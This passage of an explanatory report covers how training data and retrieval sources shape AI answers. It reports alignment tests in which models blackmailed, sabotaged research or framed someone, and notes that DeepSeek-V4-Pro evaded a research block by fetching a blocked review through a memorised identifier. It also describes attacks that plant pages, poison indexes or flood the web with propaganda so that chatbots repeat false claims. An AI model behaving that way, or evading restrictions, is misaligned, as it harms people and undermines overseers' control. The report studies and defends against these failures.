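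For the advice dataset, Claude wrote a first answer and then revised it to fit its constitution, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues describe in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) as a detailed account of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. The model trained on unrevised answers misbehaved in 19% of tests, compared with about 1% for the model trained on revised ones. The same model wrote both sets of answers for the same company, so their content differed but their origin was practically identical.

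Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In separate tests, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. A language model wrote all of this material, and the stories were openly fictional, so a developer who admitted only authentic human records would have excluded it. The same developer might well have kept the science fiction, since a published novel has a named author and a date.

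A company that selects training documents to shape a model's character also decides what that character should be. A reviewer in Lawfare calls the constitution's values aggressively "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Another company could use the same technique to make a model loyal to that company, and the documents' provenance would be just as clear.

It's uncertain how far the improvements extend. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas close to the test lowered the measured rate of misconduct without improving results on separate audits. Claude also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The improvements from the advice and story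 datasets did carry over to situations unlike those in the data, so these datasets may be among the exceptions, but the tests covered only a few kinds of scenario.

Those tests measured blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. These behaviors involve some deceit, but unlike MASK, the tests don't check whether a model contradicts its own beliefs. Anthropic addressed deception more directly in August 2026, when it reported that AI agents had found fine-tuning methods that reduced deception and several other failures. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger, but Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

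## How is a model confined to chosen sources, and where does confinement fail?

A developer who can't vet billions of training documents can still control which documents a model receives when it answers a question. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer questions about medicines only from current drug labels. The hospital would probably use retrieval-augmented generation, and it could restrict the sources at several points in that process. Some restrictions prevent the model from receiving other sources, while others only make that less likely.

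### From the index to the citation

The strictest control is to limit the index, the store of documents that the search component looks through. If the hospital loads only drug labels, no search can return a forum post. *Domain-specific Information Retrieval* (Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury, 2026) describes the simplest version, vertical search, as web search with an index restricted to certain documents. Google's search tools for patents and academic papers work roughly this way.

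The hospital could instead let the chatbot search the live web but give the search tool an allowlist. This is also a hard limit if software rejects pages from other sites before they reach the model. The software must follow each link to its final address, because search tools may return redirects. An allowlist of whole sites can also be too coarse. Einarsson and colleagues mention Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site with a separate section for opinion pieces by members of the public. Allowing the whole site would let in those pieces along with the news.

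Next, the search component ranks what it has found, usually by how similar each passage is to the question. The hospital could add a score for the reliability of each source, so that a label outranks a blog post. But ranking only compares the pages found, so if the only page on a subject is a bad one, it still comes first unless the hospital also sets a minimum score.

The hospital could also list its preferred sites in the prompt, but this wouldn't prevent the model from using other pages that the search tool returns.

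Finally, software can check the finished answer. It can easily confirm that every cited address is on the list, but checking that each cited passage supports the claim it is cited for is harder and usually requires another model.

| Where the developer intervenes | Kind of control | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Index | Hard limit | The chosen documents may be wrong or out of date |
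| Allowlist on the search tool | Hard limit | An allowed site may carry weak pages |
| Ranking by reliability | Preference | A weak page wins if it has no competition |
| Preferred sites in the prompt | Request | The model may cite other sites |
| Check on citations | Hard limit on what reaches the user, if the check works | The answer may accurately repeat a false source |

Developers often combine several of these controls. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first answers from memory and scores its own confidence. If the score is too low, the system searches trusted archives for that subject, discards irrelevant documents, writes a new answer and checks each claim against what it found. If that fails, it searches the open web, and if that also fails, it returns an apology.

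They tested the system on 650 questions with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. A second model judged its answers against those Llama gave unaided. The system won 83.7% of the comparisons on questions about who held a post at a certain time, and 78.0% on numerical facts. It still tended to go wrong when a question contained a false assumption. The results don't show how much the trusted archives contributed, since any search might have helped such a small model. The system also isn't confined to trusted sources, because it skips the search when the model is confident in its answer and can turn to the open web for difficult questions.

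### What a list in the prompt achieves

In April 2026 Einarsson and colleagues measured how well it works to ask a model, in the prompt, to use chosen sources. They were preparing a public information service for Iceland's referendum on reopening talks about joining the European Union. They put 287 questions on the subject to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with web search, twice each: once with a prompt that included a section on choosing sources, with a list of trusted domains, and once with the same prompt without that section. Of the 574 requests, 549 produced an answer.

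With the list, 21% of 1,183 citations went to listed sites, compared with 12% of 1,330 without it. The average answer had about 0.9 citations to listed sites with the list and 0.6 without it, and more than three citations to other sites in both cases.

The experiment measures how closely the chatbot kept to the list, not the quality of its sources. An unlisted site can be reliable, and the listed sites may have had nothing on some of the questions. Still, an institution that told the public its chatbot relied on the listed sites would have been wrong about roughly four citations in five.

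The choice of sources was also unstable. RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster, received 50 citations with the list and 50 without it. The version of the service that the team was preparing to launch used the same model and a nearly identical prompt, but it never cited RÚV in 287 answers. It also cited Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster opposed to EU membership, far more often than the experimental version did. The only known differences were that the experiment collected citations in a structured format and that the two runs took place a few days apart. If changes that small can remove a country's main news source, an institution can't check its citations once and assume they will stay the same. An allowlist in the search tool would at least fix the set of sources that a search can return.

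### Pages planted for models to repeat

Confinement is most clearly useful against pages that people publish to get AI models to repeat them. In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain put a page on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, ChatGPT and Gemini were soon crediting him with this skill. Einarsson and colleagues write that AI assistants repeated the invented claim as fact within a day. The topic was easy to dominate because hardly anyone had ever searched for it.

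Checking the page's origin wouldn't have helped much, because that was already clear. A named journalist with a respected employer wrote and published it on his own site, and he could have signed it with a valid Content Credential. An allowlist would have excluded the page, but only because nobody had vetted his personal website as a source on competitive eating.

A data void is a subject with little or no reliable coverage. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 data voids, planted one page in each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of 504 answers, and nearly all of those included its content and a link to it. The rate depended heavily on where the page was published. Pages on new sites that the team hadn't submitted to search engines never appeared, and excluding them raised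 the rate to 42.3%. For pages on well-established sites, the rate was 38% in ChatGPT, 52% in Sonar Pro and 78% in Gemini.

Only 26.8% of the answers that used planted material included a warning or expressed doubt about it, so about 22% of all answers used the material without any caution. Asking a sceptical question had no clear effect on whether the planted page appeared, but it made a warning more likely. Warnings appeared in 41% of affected answers to sceptical questions, compared with 16% for neutral questions.

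These rates apply to questions about invented subjects from people who have already heard the invented term, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts read the top Google results for 458 questions, many chosen because the sources were likely to disagree. The experts found misinformation in only five cases, and the paper's example is a web page with the wrong release date for a television series. For an ordinary question, good pages usually keep a planted one out of the top results.

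Planted text can also get into a private index. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) cites security research in which a handful of poisoned passages could steer a model towards false or harmful answers. The hospital's index would protect patients only if the hospital controlled who could add to it. If the index automatically copied a shared folder, anyone with access to the folder could plant a false dose.

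### Propaganda networks

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a European language model, summarises findings on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM described over 190 of its sites. The network published more than 3.6 million articles that year, apparently to influence language models rather than human readers. This tactic became known as LLM grooming.

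NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has produced most of the well-known figures on whether chatbots repeat such claims. Its tests use false claims that are circulating online:

- In August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025).
- In January 2026, the rate for 11 chatbots was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). This is the latest overall rate that NewsGuard has published openly.
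- For claims from the Pravda network in particular, chatbots either repeated the claim or failed to respond 24% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025).

Part of the rise between 2024 and 2025 probably came from two changes to chatbots. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers gave chatbots web access that year and made them decline fewer questions. Both changes made the chatbots more useful but also gave them more opportunities to repeat something false.

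The figures vary too much to show a precise trend. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a failure rate of 25%, down from 40% a month earlier, and the chatbots can't have improved that much in four weeks. The January 2026 test used only ten false claims, so a single claim that fooled every chatbot would have added ten percentage points to the failure rate.

Some researchers doubt that grooming explains much of this. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test, run from Manchester and Bern, of four chatbots on 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. According to figures quoted by UTS (2025), an Australian university, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Kremlin-linked site. The study attributes such references to data voids rather than to a successful campaign to flood the web. It was small and used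 different prompts from NewsGuard's, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that NewsGuard's rate of a third depends heavily on choosing new, poorly covered claims.

A more recent comparison is also fairly reassuring. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that they failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. With ordinary search engines, every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story in 18 of 120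 cases, or 15%. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search engines.

All six chatbots had web access, so open-web retrieval doesn't automatically spread propaganda. ChatGPT identified Chinese state media as the apparent source of the figures for a Taiwanese petition. Source quality still seemed to matter for at least one model, Anthropic's Claude, which cited state-aligned sites more often in the answers where it failed to debunk the story.

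Reliable coverage also helps models reject false claims. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had examined and 76% of the rest, though fact-checkers may pick stories that are easier to refute. A published correction doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it had written about the claims.

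An allowlist handles these networks better than a blocklist because a propagandist can register a new domain faster than a curator can block it, but the new domain won't be on anyone's allowlist. Confinement also helps against impersonation. When NPR asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*. The story actually came from a fake video using the magazine's name, and *Le Point* had never published it. A chatbot that could cite only *Le Point*'s own website would have found no such article.

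### The wrong passage, or the right one misread

Once the hospital has locked its index, strangers can't add documents, but the chatbot can still retrieve the wrong passage from those it has. Wu and colleagues tested how well retrievers tell true text from false. They gave each retriever the beginning of a passage and four possible continuations, one correct and three with a single detail changed. The retrievers typically chose the correct one 25–35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The language models they were adapted from scored 60–70%.

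The team then added 996 continuations from other questions to the best retriever's options. Its accuracy fell only from 33.3% to 26.6%, although guessing would now score 0.1%. So it was still good at finding the right subject, and most of its errors involved sentences that differed in one detail. This is a harsh test because nobody trains retrievers to spot altered details, but two versions of a drug label can differ in this way. If the 2008 and 2025 Ambien labels were both in the index, the similarity score would do little to help the search component choose between "5 mg" and "10 mg".

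Retrievers are also sensitive to wording. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rephrase the correct answers to resemble the questions less, two systems still correctly answered only about 30% of the questions they had previously got right. If a patient asks how many sleeping pills to take, a retriever might return an old leaflet in plain language instead of the current label, because the label uses the phrase "recommended initial dose".

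Even passages from vetted pages can mislead when the search component cuts them out of a longer document. Cattan and colleagues give the example of "When did Toyota first come?", for which short search extracts gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a car.

Even with the right documents, the model may add something they don't contain. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested this with 300 news articles, court documents and academic papers about the proposed US ban on TikTok. They asked five questions of ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads and cites passages from them. They supplied 10, 100 or all 300 documents with each question, but ChatGPT accepted at most 100.

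Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination, meaning content that the documents didn't support. Hallucinations appeared in 2 of NotebookLM's 15 answers (13%) and in 10 of the 25 from ChatGPT and Gemini (40%). The researchers think NotebookLM's citations help keep it close to its sources. That's plausible, but the tools also differ in other ways, one person marked all the answers, and with only 40 answers the gap could partly be chance. The tests used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in July and August 2025, and newer models have since replaced both.

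The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often, they added confident remarks about a document's purpose or audience, or presented someone's opinion as fact. For instance, a senator's view at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. Giving the tools fewer documents didn't eliminate these errors. On the most specific question, which concerned two documents, ChatGPT and Gemini made errors no matter how many other documents they had.

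Losing the attribution is especially damaging in a collection chosen for its provenance. For example, when the city chemist writes 14 micrograms of lead instead of 41, "the city's chemist reported 14 micrograms" is true, but "the water contained 14 micrograms" is false. A model that leaves out the chemist discards the provenance that the archivist worked to establish.

### Claims from memory

A closed collection doesn't prevent a model from using what it learned in training. In the TikTok study, ChatGPT presented the possible ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea that wasn't in the document it cited. The idea might have come from training or from faulty reasoning, and a reader couldn't tell which.

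The usual instruction to answer only from the supplied passages is a request, like the list of preferred sites, but models may follow it more readily. In the Icelandic service's curated mode, the model usually reported when its articles didn't contain an answer. A hard limit would require a program that checks every claim against the passages and blocks unsupported ones, as the last stage of Haque's system does. The program would also block correct claims from the model's memory that the passages don't support, which an institution accountable for every sentence would presumably want.

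Citations alone don't show that a claim came from the source. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines in March 2025 and concluded that all of them were bad at citing news. Citations have improved since then, but problems remain. NPR describes a 2026 paper from Washington University in St. Louis that found cited pages didn't support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. Only a small fraction of these claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. Google replied that its overviews sometimes draw on several pages.

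### When vetted documents disagree

Reputable sources disagree all the time, and the right response depends on why. Cattan and colleagues sorted their 458 questions by the kind of conflict among the search results, and set out how a model should respond to each. The last column applies their scheme to zolpidem:

| Kind of conflict | Questions | What the model should do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
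| None | 161 | Answer directly | Every label gives the same dose |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the answers | One page gives the dose for women, another the dose for men |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Describe the disagreement neutrally | Two trials reach different conclusions about long-term use |
| Outdated information | 62 | Use the most recent source | The 2008 label and the 2025 label |
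| Misinformation | 5 | Disregard the false source | A website invents a dose |

Vetting is aimed mainly at misinformation, the last row, which was by far the rarest. Outdated information was 12 times as common, even though all the pages came from the open web. The mix reflects how the team chose its questions, not what people normally ask. Still, a vetted collection could easily have more outdated information. The curated articles in the Icelandic service, for instance, dated from 2011 to 2013.

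The models that Cattan and colleagues tested in 2025 generally gave accurate answers that the sources supported, but they often handled conflicts between sources badly, for example by picking one side of a real debate. Telling the models to identify the type of conflict before answering improved their responses substantially but didn't eliminate the problem. This instruction is easy to add, and it should work as well in a closed collection as on the open web.

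A model also needs some basis for deciding which source to believe. Guerra and colleagues examined whether features that are supposed to make a page more persuasive to AI search tools, such as statistics and references to other sources, affected whether a planted page appeared. They found no sign of an effect and ruled out a large one. The standing of the site hosting the page mattered far more. Standing is a sensible cue on the open web, but it reflects how established a site is rather than whether its pages are accurate.

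Inside a vetted collection the cue mostly disappears, because every document comes from a respectable source. The model then has to rely on details such as the date, the author and whether a later document replaced an earlier one, which it can use only if they are supplied with the text. Many systems split documents into short passages before searching them. If the date appears only on the first page of a label, the passage with the dose may reach the model without the date. A date can also mislead, because a pharmacy that reposts the 2008 label today gives it a recent date. The hospital would do better to record each label's revision date when adding it to the index, and to remove the old version when a new one arrives.

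## Do vetted sources give better answers than the open web?

The fairest test is to ask the same model the same questions twice and change only the sources. Few studies have done this, and most of them are in medicine. Models generally did better with vetted sources, but the benefit is narrower than it appears from the headline figures, partly because researchers often wrote the questions from the same documents that the restricted model could search. The experiments also don't directly measure honesty, since none of them recorded what the model itself represented as true.

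### Neurology questions

*Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from Perplexity, an AI search company. Each model answered 130 neurology questions four times while searching the open web and four times while searching only two sites, those of the American Academy of Neurology (AAN) and its journals.

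Two neurologists rated every answer as correct, inaccurate or wrong, without knowing which model or setting had produced it, and a third resolved disagreements. "Inaccurate" answers were partly incomplete or had minor errors that could mislead. "Wrong" answers were incorrect, very incomplete or potentially harmful.

| Model | Correct with open web | Correct with two sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonar | 314 of 520 (60%) | 406 of 520 (78%) |
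| Sonar-Pro | 415 of 520 (80%) | 456 of 520 (88%) |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 422 of 520 (81%) | 463 of 520 (89%) |

The allowlist improved all three models' answers. With Sonar, it also reduced the rate of wrong answers from 12% to about 8%. With the other two, that rate barely changed, and nearly all of the improvement came from inaccurate answers becoming correct. This is useful to a neurologist, who gets the whole recommendation instead of most of it. But these results suggest that an allowlist would do little to stop a good model from giving harmful advice.

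The study's main weakness is the source of its questions. The researchers took 13 recent AAN guidelines, chose five points from each, and wrote two questions about each point, according to their earlier paper, *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*. The correct answer was therefore whatever the AAN recommended, and the restricted models could search only the AAN's pages and journals. A model on the open web might have found an equally sound European guideline and lost marks for following it.

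Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that they had partly reworded the questions, that no model came close to a perfect score, and that OpenEvidence, a medical search tool with a broader collection of literature, did about as well, with 82.5% correct. The OpenEvidence result is arguably evidence of the problem instead, because the score is close to what the two better Perplexity models achieved on the open web and several points below what they achieved with the allowlist. But OpenEvidence doesn't disclose how it works, so the comparison is weak evidence. Masanneck and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to keep the AAN questions but restrict the models to European guidelines.

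### Cancer questions in Japan

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, partly avoided this problem by including questions that their vetted source didn't cover. They built three chatbots with each of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One answered from the Cancer Information Service (CIS), a website that Japan's National Cancer Center writes and reviews, another answered from Google results, and the third had no sources.

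Each chatbot received 62 questions in Japanese, with an instruction to admit when it didn't know. The CIS website covered 31 of them. The other 31 came from concerns that people had posted on Yahoo! Answers, a public forum, and the researchers confirmed that CIS had no information about them.

The researchers counted invented names, incorrect information and claims without evidence as hallucinations. They also counted hedged claims that could cause medical harm. For example, when asked which mushroom was most effective against cancer, both Google chatbots recommended turkey tail, which the researchers classified as a hallucination.

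| Chatbot | Covered questions answered | Answers with hallucinations | Uncovered questions answered | Answers with hallucinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 with CIS | 22 of 31 | 0 | 0 of 31 | – |
| GPT-3.5 with CIS | 30 of 31 | 2 | 0 of 31 | – |
| GPT-4 with Google | 14 of 31 | 2 | 16 of 31 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 with Google | 28 of 31 | 3 | 22 of 31 | 11 |
| GPT-4 without sources | 31 of 31 | 12 | 31 of 31 | 11 |
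| GPT-3.5 without sources | 31 of 31 | 15 | 31 of 31 | 10 |

The paper's abstract gives a hallucination rate of 6% for GPT-4 with Google, but only for the covered questions. Across all 62 questions, the rate was 13%. The chatbot declined more than half of the questions, and 8 of the 30 answers it gave (27%) contained a hallucination.

On the covered questions, the choice of source made little difference to hallucinations. They appeared in 2 of the CIS chatbots' 52 answers and 5 of the Google chatbots' 42, a gap that could easily be chance. Most of the overall difference came from the uncovered questions, where 17 of the Google chatbots' 38 answers contained a hallucination and the CIS chatbots declined every question.

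So the vetted source prevented errors mostly because it lacked the information the model needed to answer. That can still be a good outcome. When someone asked for a hospital in a particular district of Sapporo, GPT-4 with CIS replied that its text didn't contain the information, while both chatbots without sources named a hospital that doesn't exist.

With GPT-4, the CIS and Google chatbots each gave 22 answers without hallucinations, although some answers in the study were vague. The Google chatbot also gave eight answers with hallucinations, while the CIS chatbot gave none, so a cancer patient would probably be better off with the CIS chatbot. The choice is harder with GPT-3.5, because the Google chatbot gave more answers without hallucinations (36 versus 28) but also more with them (14 versus 2).

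Nishisako and colleagues estimate that the odds of a hallucination were 9.4 times as high with Google as with CIS. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 17.5, so the true effect could be small or very large. One clinician classified the answers and consulted a more experienced colleague about unclear cases. The CIS and Google chatbots differed in their search components as well as their sources. Nobody checked whether the Google results were accurate, so the study can't show how many hallucinations came from bad websites rather than from the model.

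The researchers ran the two models in 2024. Both are now very old and would be poor guides to what a current chatbot does with a page of Google results.

### Questions about Iceland and the EU

The Icelandic evaluation used a newer model, Google's Gemini. Einarsson and colleagues generated 287 questions from material about the 2026 referendum debate, not from the vetted collection. The service answered each question twice, first from about 670 articles that experts had written and editors had approved, and then from the open web. Five reviewers completed 551 evaluations of 449 answers. They marked each answer pass or fail on seven criteria, including factual accuracy, and could separately flag any source it cited.

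Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers (65 of 187) and 6% of the curated ones (16 of 262). These figures aren't comparable because the reviewers applied different criteria. They could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but they could flag a curated article only as outdated, since editors had already approved it.

The reviewed web answers cited 1,088 sources, and reviewers flagged about one in ten, 87 times as untrustworthy and 23 times as irrelevant. Their most common complaints were that a page came from a partisan outlet, that it was an opinion piece, or that the model should have cited a primary source. None of these complaints means the page was false. For example, an opponent of EU membership can report a fishing quota correctly, though a public service might reasonably prefer to cite the fisheries ministry.

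The web answers addressed the question in 91.5% of evaluations, compared with 48.5% for the curated ones. The curated articles dated from 2011 to 2013 and often contained nothing relevant to a debate taking place in 2026. In 87% of the evaluations where a curated answer did not address the question, the answer included a notice that the material was insufficient.

An answer that consists of such a notice tends to fail other criteria too. Counting everything, reviewers judged 81% of web answers and 71% of curated ones factually accurate. Among answers that did address the question, the order reversed, with 89% of curated answers and 85% of web answers accurate, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Curated answers did have a clear lead on three other criteria:

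| Among answers that addressed the question | Curated | Open web |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factually accurate | 89% | 85% |
| Sources relevant | 78% | 65% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 92% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 87% | 72% |

Even the small lead in accuracy may overstate how much better the curated collection is, because the two percentages come from different sets of questions. The old articles could presumably answer questions about settled matters, such as how the EU makes laws, more often than questions about last month's argument in parliament. Settled questions are probably easier to get right from any source.

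Weak sources also didn't clearly lead to false answers. Reviewers found hallucinations in 16% of the web answers with a flagged source and 8% of those without one. That difference wasn't statistically significant either, but a real doubling would matter, and the study may have been too small to detect one.

The reviewers were social science students with a background in European affairs, and they could see whether an answer cited the curated articles or the web. Only 82 of the 449 answers had more than one reviewer, and reviewers agreed only weakly on whether an answer was publishable. The web version was also instructed to prefer reputable sites, but it followed this instruction only loosely.

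The age of the collection matters more than any of this. The experiment compared the web with vetted articles that nobody had updated for 13 years, so it is weak evidence of how a well-maintained collection would perform. It does suggest that a fairly strong model using the open web can produce answers about as accurate as those from expert articles, even when the sources look bad to a reviewer.

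### When reviewers can tell which answer is which

Hiding the sources from reviewers may not be enough to prevent bias. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, asked five models 50 questions about the German guideline for cancer of the mouth, with and without passages from the guideline. They removed citations and similar clues before three experts scored the answers. The experts still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time whether a model had used the guideline.

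This may have affected the scores. When the experts rescored a guideline-based chatbot on the edited text, its average rose from 3.80 to 4.78 out of 5, which the researchers consider consistent with raters expecting guideline-based answers to be better. If specialists can recognise a vetted source from the wording alone, the Icelandic students had even more opportunity to favour one version, because they could see the links.

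Vollmer and colleagues therefore relied more on an automated judge that wasn't shown which answers had used the guideline. In its ratings, the guideline reduced the share of answers with hallucinations from 42% to 4% and raised accuracy by 0.64 points on a five-point scale. These effects are large, but the study compared the guideline with no sources at all, not with the open web. Another 17 of the 50 questions asked for details such as how strongly the guideline recommended something, which a model without the document could often only guess.

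### Giving the model the right document

The complaint about where the questions came from mostly doesn't apply when the questions are about a particular document. Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 short patient cases for *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, all on points where American guidelines conflict with those of another country or region. For example, US protocols favour an early CT scan for a suspected stroke, while French protocols favour an early MRI.

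The researchers asked three models which scan to order under a named guideline, once for the American guideline and once for the other. They then repeated the 60 questions with web search switched on, and again with the guideline attached as a PDF:

| Model | Memory only | Web search | Guideline attached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 | 57% | 85% | 95% |
| Mistral Large | 55% | 73% | 87% |
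| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 65% | 90% |

Attaching the guideline gave the best results with every model. Web search came fairly close with o3 but added little with DeepSeek R1. Only half of DeepSeek's answers about non-American guidelines were right after a web search, compared with 87% when the guideline was attached.

With 60 questions per model, the exact figures are uncertain, and all three models date from 2024 or 2025. The models also didn't have to search for the document, because it was attached, so the experiment shows the most a vetted collection could achieve. A hospital's chatbot would have to find the right guideline among hundreds.

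Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) also tested that step in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, the largest and most recent of these comparisons. The team, mostly from Google Research, used software to generate 3,200 patient scenarios from 354 US entries in BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians with an entry for each condition. Seven Gemini models then proposed how to manage each patient. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also graded all the plans, including its own. On a sample of 200, its grades matched those of physicians 89% of the time.

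Without sources, 71.6% of the weakest model's plans and 83.1% of the strongest model's earned the top grade. Google Search raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points. Results improved further when the models could choose up to five entries from the BMJ library, and most when the researchers supplied the relevant extract. With that extract, the strongest model scored 96.2%.

Gemini 3.8 Flash found the right entry for 97% of treatment scenarios, where the condition was known, but for only 56% of diagnostic scenarios, because the library files its entries by condition. Full entries also worked less well than short extracts, probably because a full entry covers many kinds of patient and the model can follow advice meant for a different kind of patient.

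As in the neurology study, the answer key came from the vetted source, so a plan could lose marks for following a different but reasonable guideline. The vetted text also couldn't have prevented many serious errors, because contraindicated treatments, unsafe doses and missed emergencies appeared in less than 1% of plans in every setting, including those without any sources. Most of the other faults were omissions or choices that weren't ideal.

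A second set of 630 scenarios covered recommendations that BMJ had changed between December 2025 and September 2026. The models averaged 70.9% without sources. Web search added 4.6 points and the updated entry added 15.0, but every model scored lower with the old entry than without sources.

This controlled experiment reproduces the problem with the 2008 Ambien label. The old and new entries came from the same respected publisher and went through similar editorial processes, but one improved the answers and the other made them worse. A developer who checked only the publisher would have accepted both.

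The same thing happened with geography. On scenarios where BMJ's American and international editions disagree, supplying the international edition improved answers to international cases by 18.9 points, compared with 4.2 for web search. Supplying the edition for the wrong region sharply reduced scores. A vetted collection's advantage over the web seems to depend heavily on whether someone has matched the document to the patient's country and the current date, a separate task from checking that the document is authentic.

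### Taking the best source away

Researchers can also reverse the comparison by leaving the open web available and blocking its most authoritative source. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) did this with Cochrane reviews, which assess all the available studies on a medical question, in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* They turned about 9,100 reviews into questions and asked eight AI systems to reach a conclusion on each using web tools, with and without access to the original review.

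Software split each answer and the review's conclusion into individual facts. It then scored the answer from 0 to 1, based on how far the review supported the answer's facts and how many of the review's facts the answer included. Blocking the reviews lowered every system's score by between 0.020 and 0.172, and the best system scored only 0.337 without them.

This fits the idea that good sources matter, but the review was again the answer key. The block also removed other material, including anything published after the review in question. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around the block by using an identifier it had memorised to request a review from another database, until the researchers fixed the problem.

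Jung and colleagues treat access to the reviews as a kind of cheating because they wanted to test whether AI systems could weigh the evidence on their own. But a search tool should find the Cochrane review for a patient who just wants a correct answer. Several consumer tools that could reach the reviews still scored only 0.361 to 0.522, and their answers were often incomplete and sometimes contradicted the review. Good sources on the open web are evidently not enough if the system doesn't find them or use them properly.

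### Do better models still benefit?

In the neurology results, the allowlist improved Sonar by 18 points and the other two by 8. This seems to suggest that better models need vetted sources less, but the difference between Sonar's and Sonar-Pro's gains may have little to do with the model's ability, since both ran on Llama 3.3 and Sonar-Pro could process more sources at once.

The better systems also had less room to improve. The allowlist reduced the number of answers that fell short of correct by a similar proportion for all three systems: 45% for Sonar, 39% for Sonar-Pro and 42% for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro.

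Another result from the study gives more support to vetting sources. Sonar's answers had half the odds of a higher rating when they cited at least one non-professional source, such as a blog or a news site. Source quality had no significant effect for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, which ran on DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because the reasoning model was better at disregarding weak pages. Sonar's result may not show that weak pages cause poor answers, since hard questions could lead to both.

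The German guideline experiment compared a wider range of models. Access to the guideline greatly improved the accuracy of the three weaker models, Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-OSS-120B. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5, the gains were small or not statistically significant. But hallucinations fell in all five. A strong model may get the main recommendation right without the guideline but still make up a detail that the guideline would have supplied.

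Accuracy gains were probably smaller because strong models' training already covers well-established medicine. It can't include recommendations that changed after it ended, and it may cover less about practice in countries that produce less medical text. Bergamaschi and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why web search helped their models with international cases but not American ones. Newer Gemini models did better on recently changed recommendations, but every model still improved with web search. The tests included only Google's smaller Flash and Flash Lite models, so the benefit could differ for the largest models.

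Strong models are still easy to mislead. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) tested models on medical questions with and without misleading text. The misleading text lowered their average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. The accuracy of GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning fell from 81.3% to 53.0%.

That test overstates the danger of an ordinary search because it gives the misleading text directly to the model. Cattan's team found hardly any misinformation among the top Google results it checked. But when a search does return a misleading page, even a strong model will often follow it on a question it could have answered correctly from memory.

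## Do specialist tools built on vetted literature beat general models?

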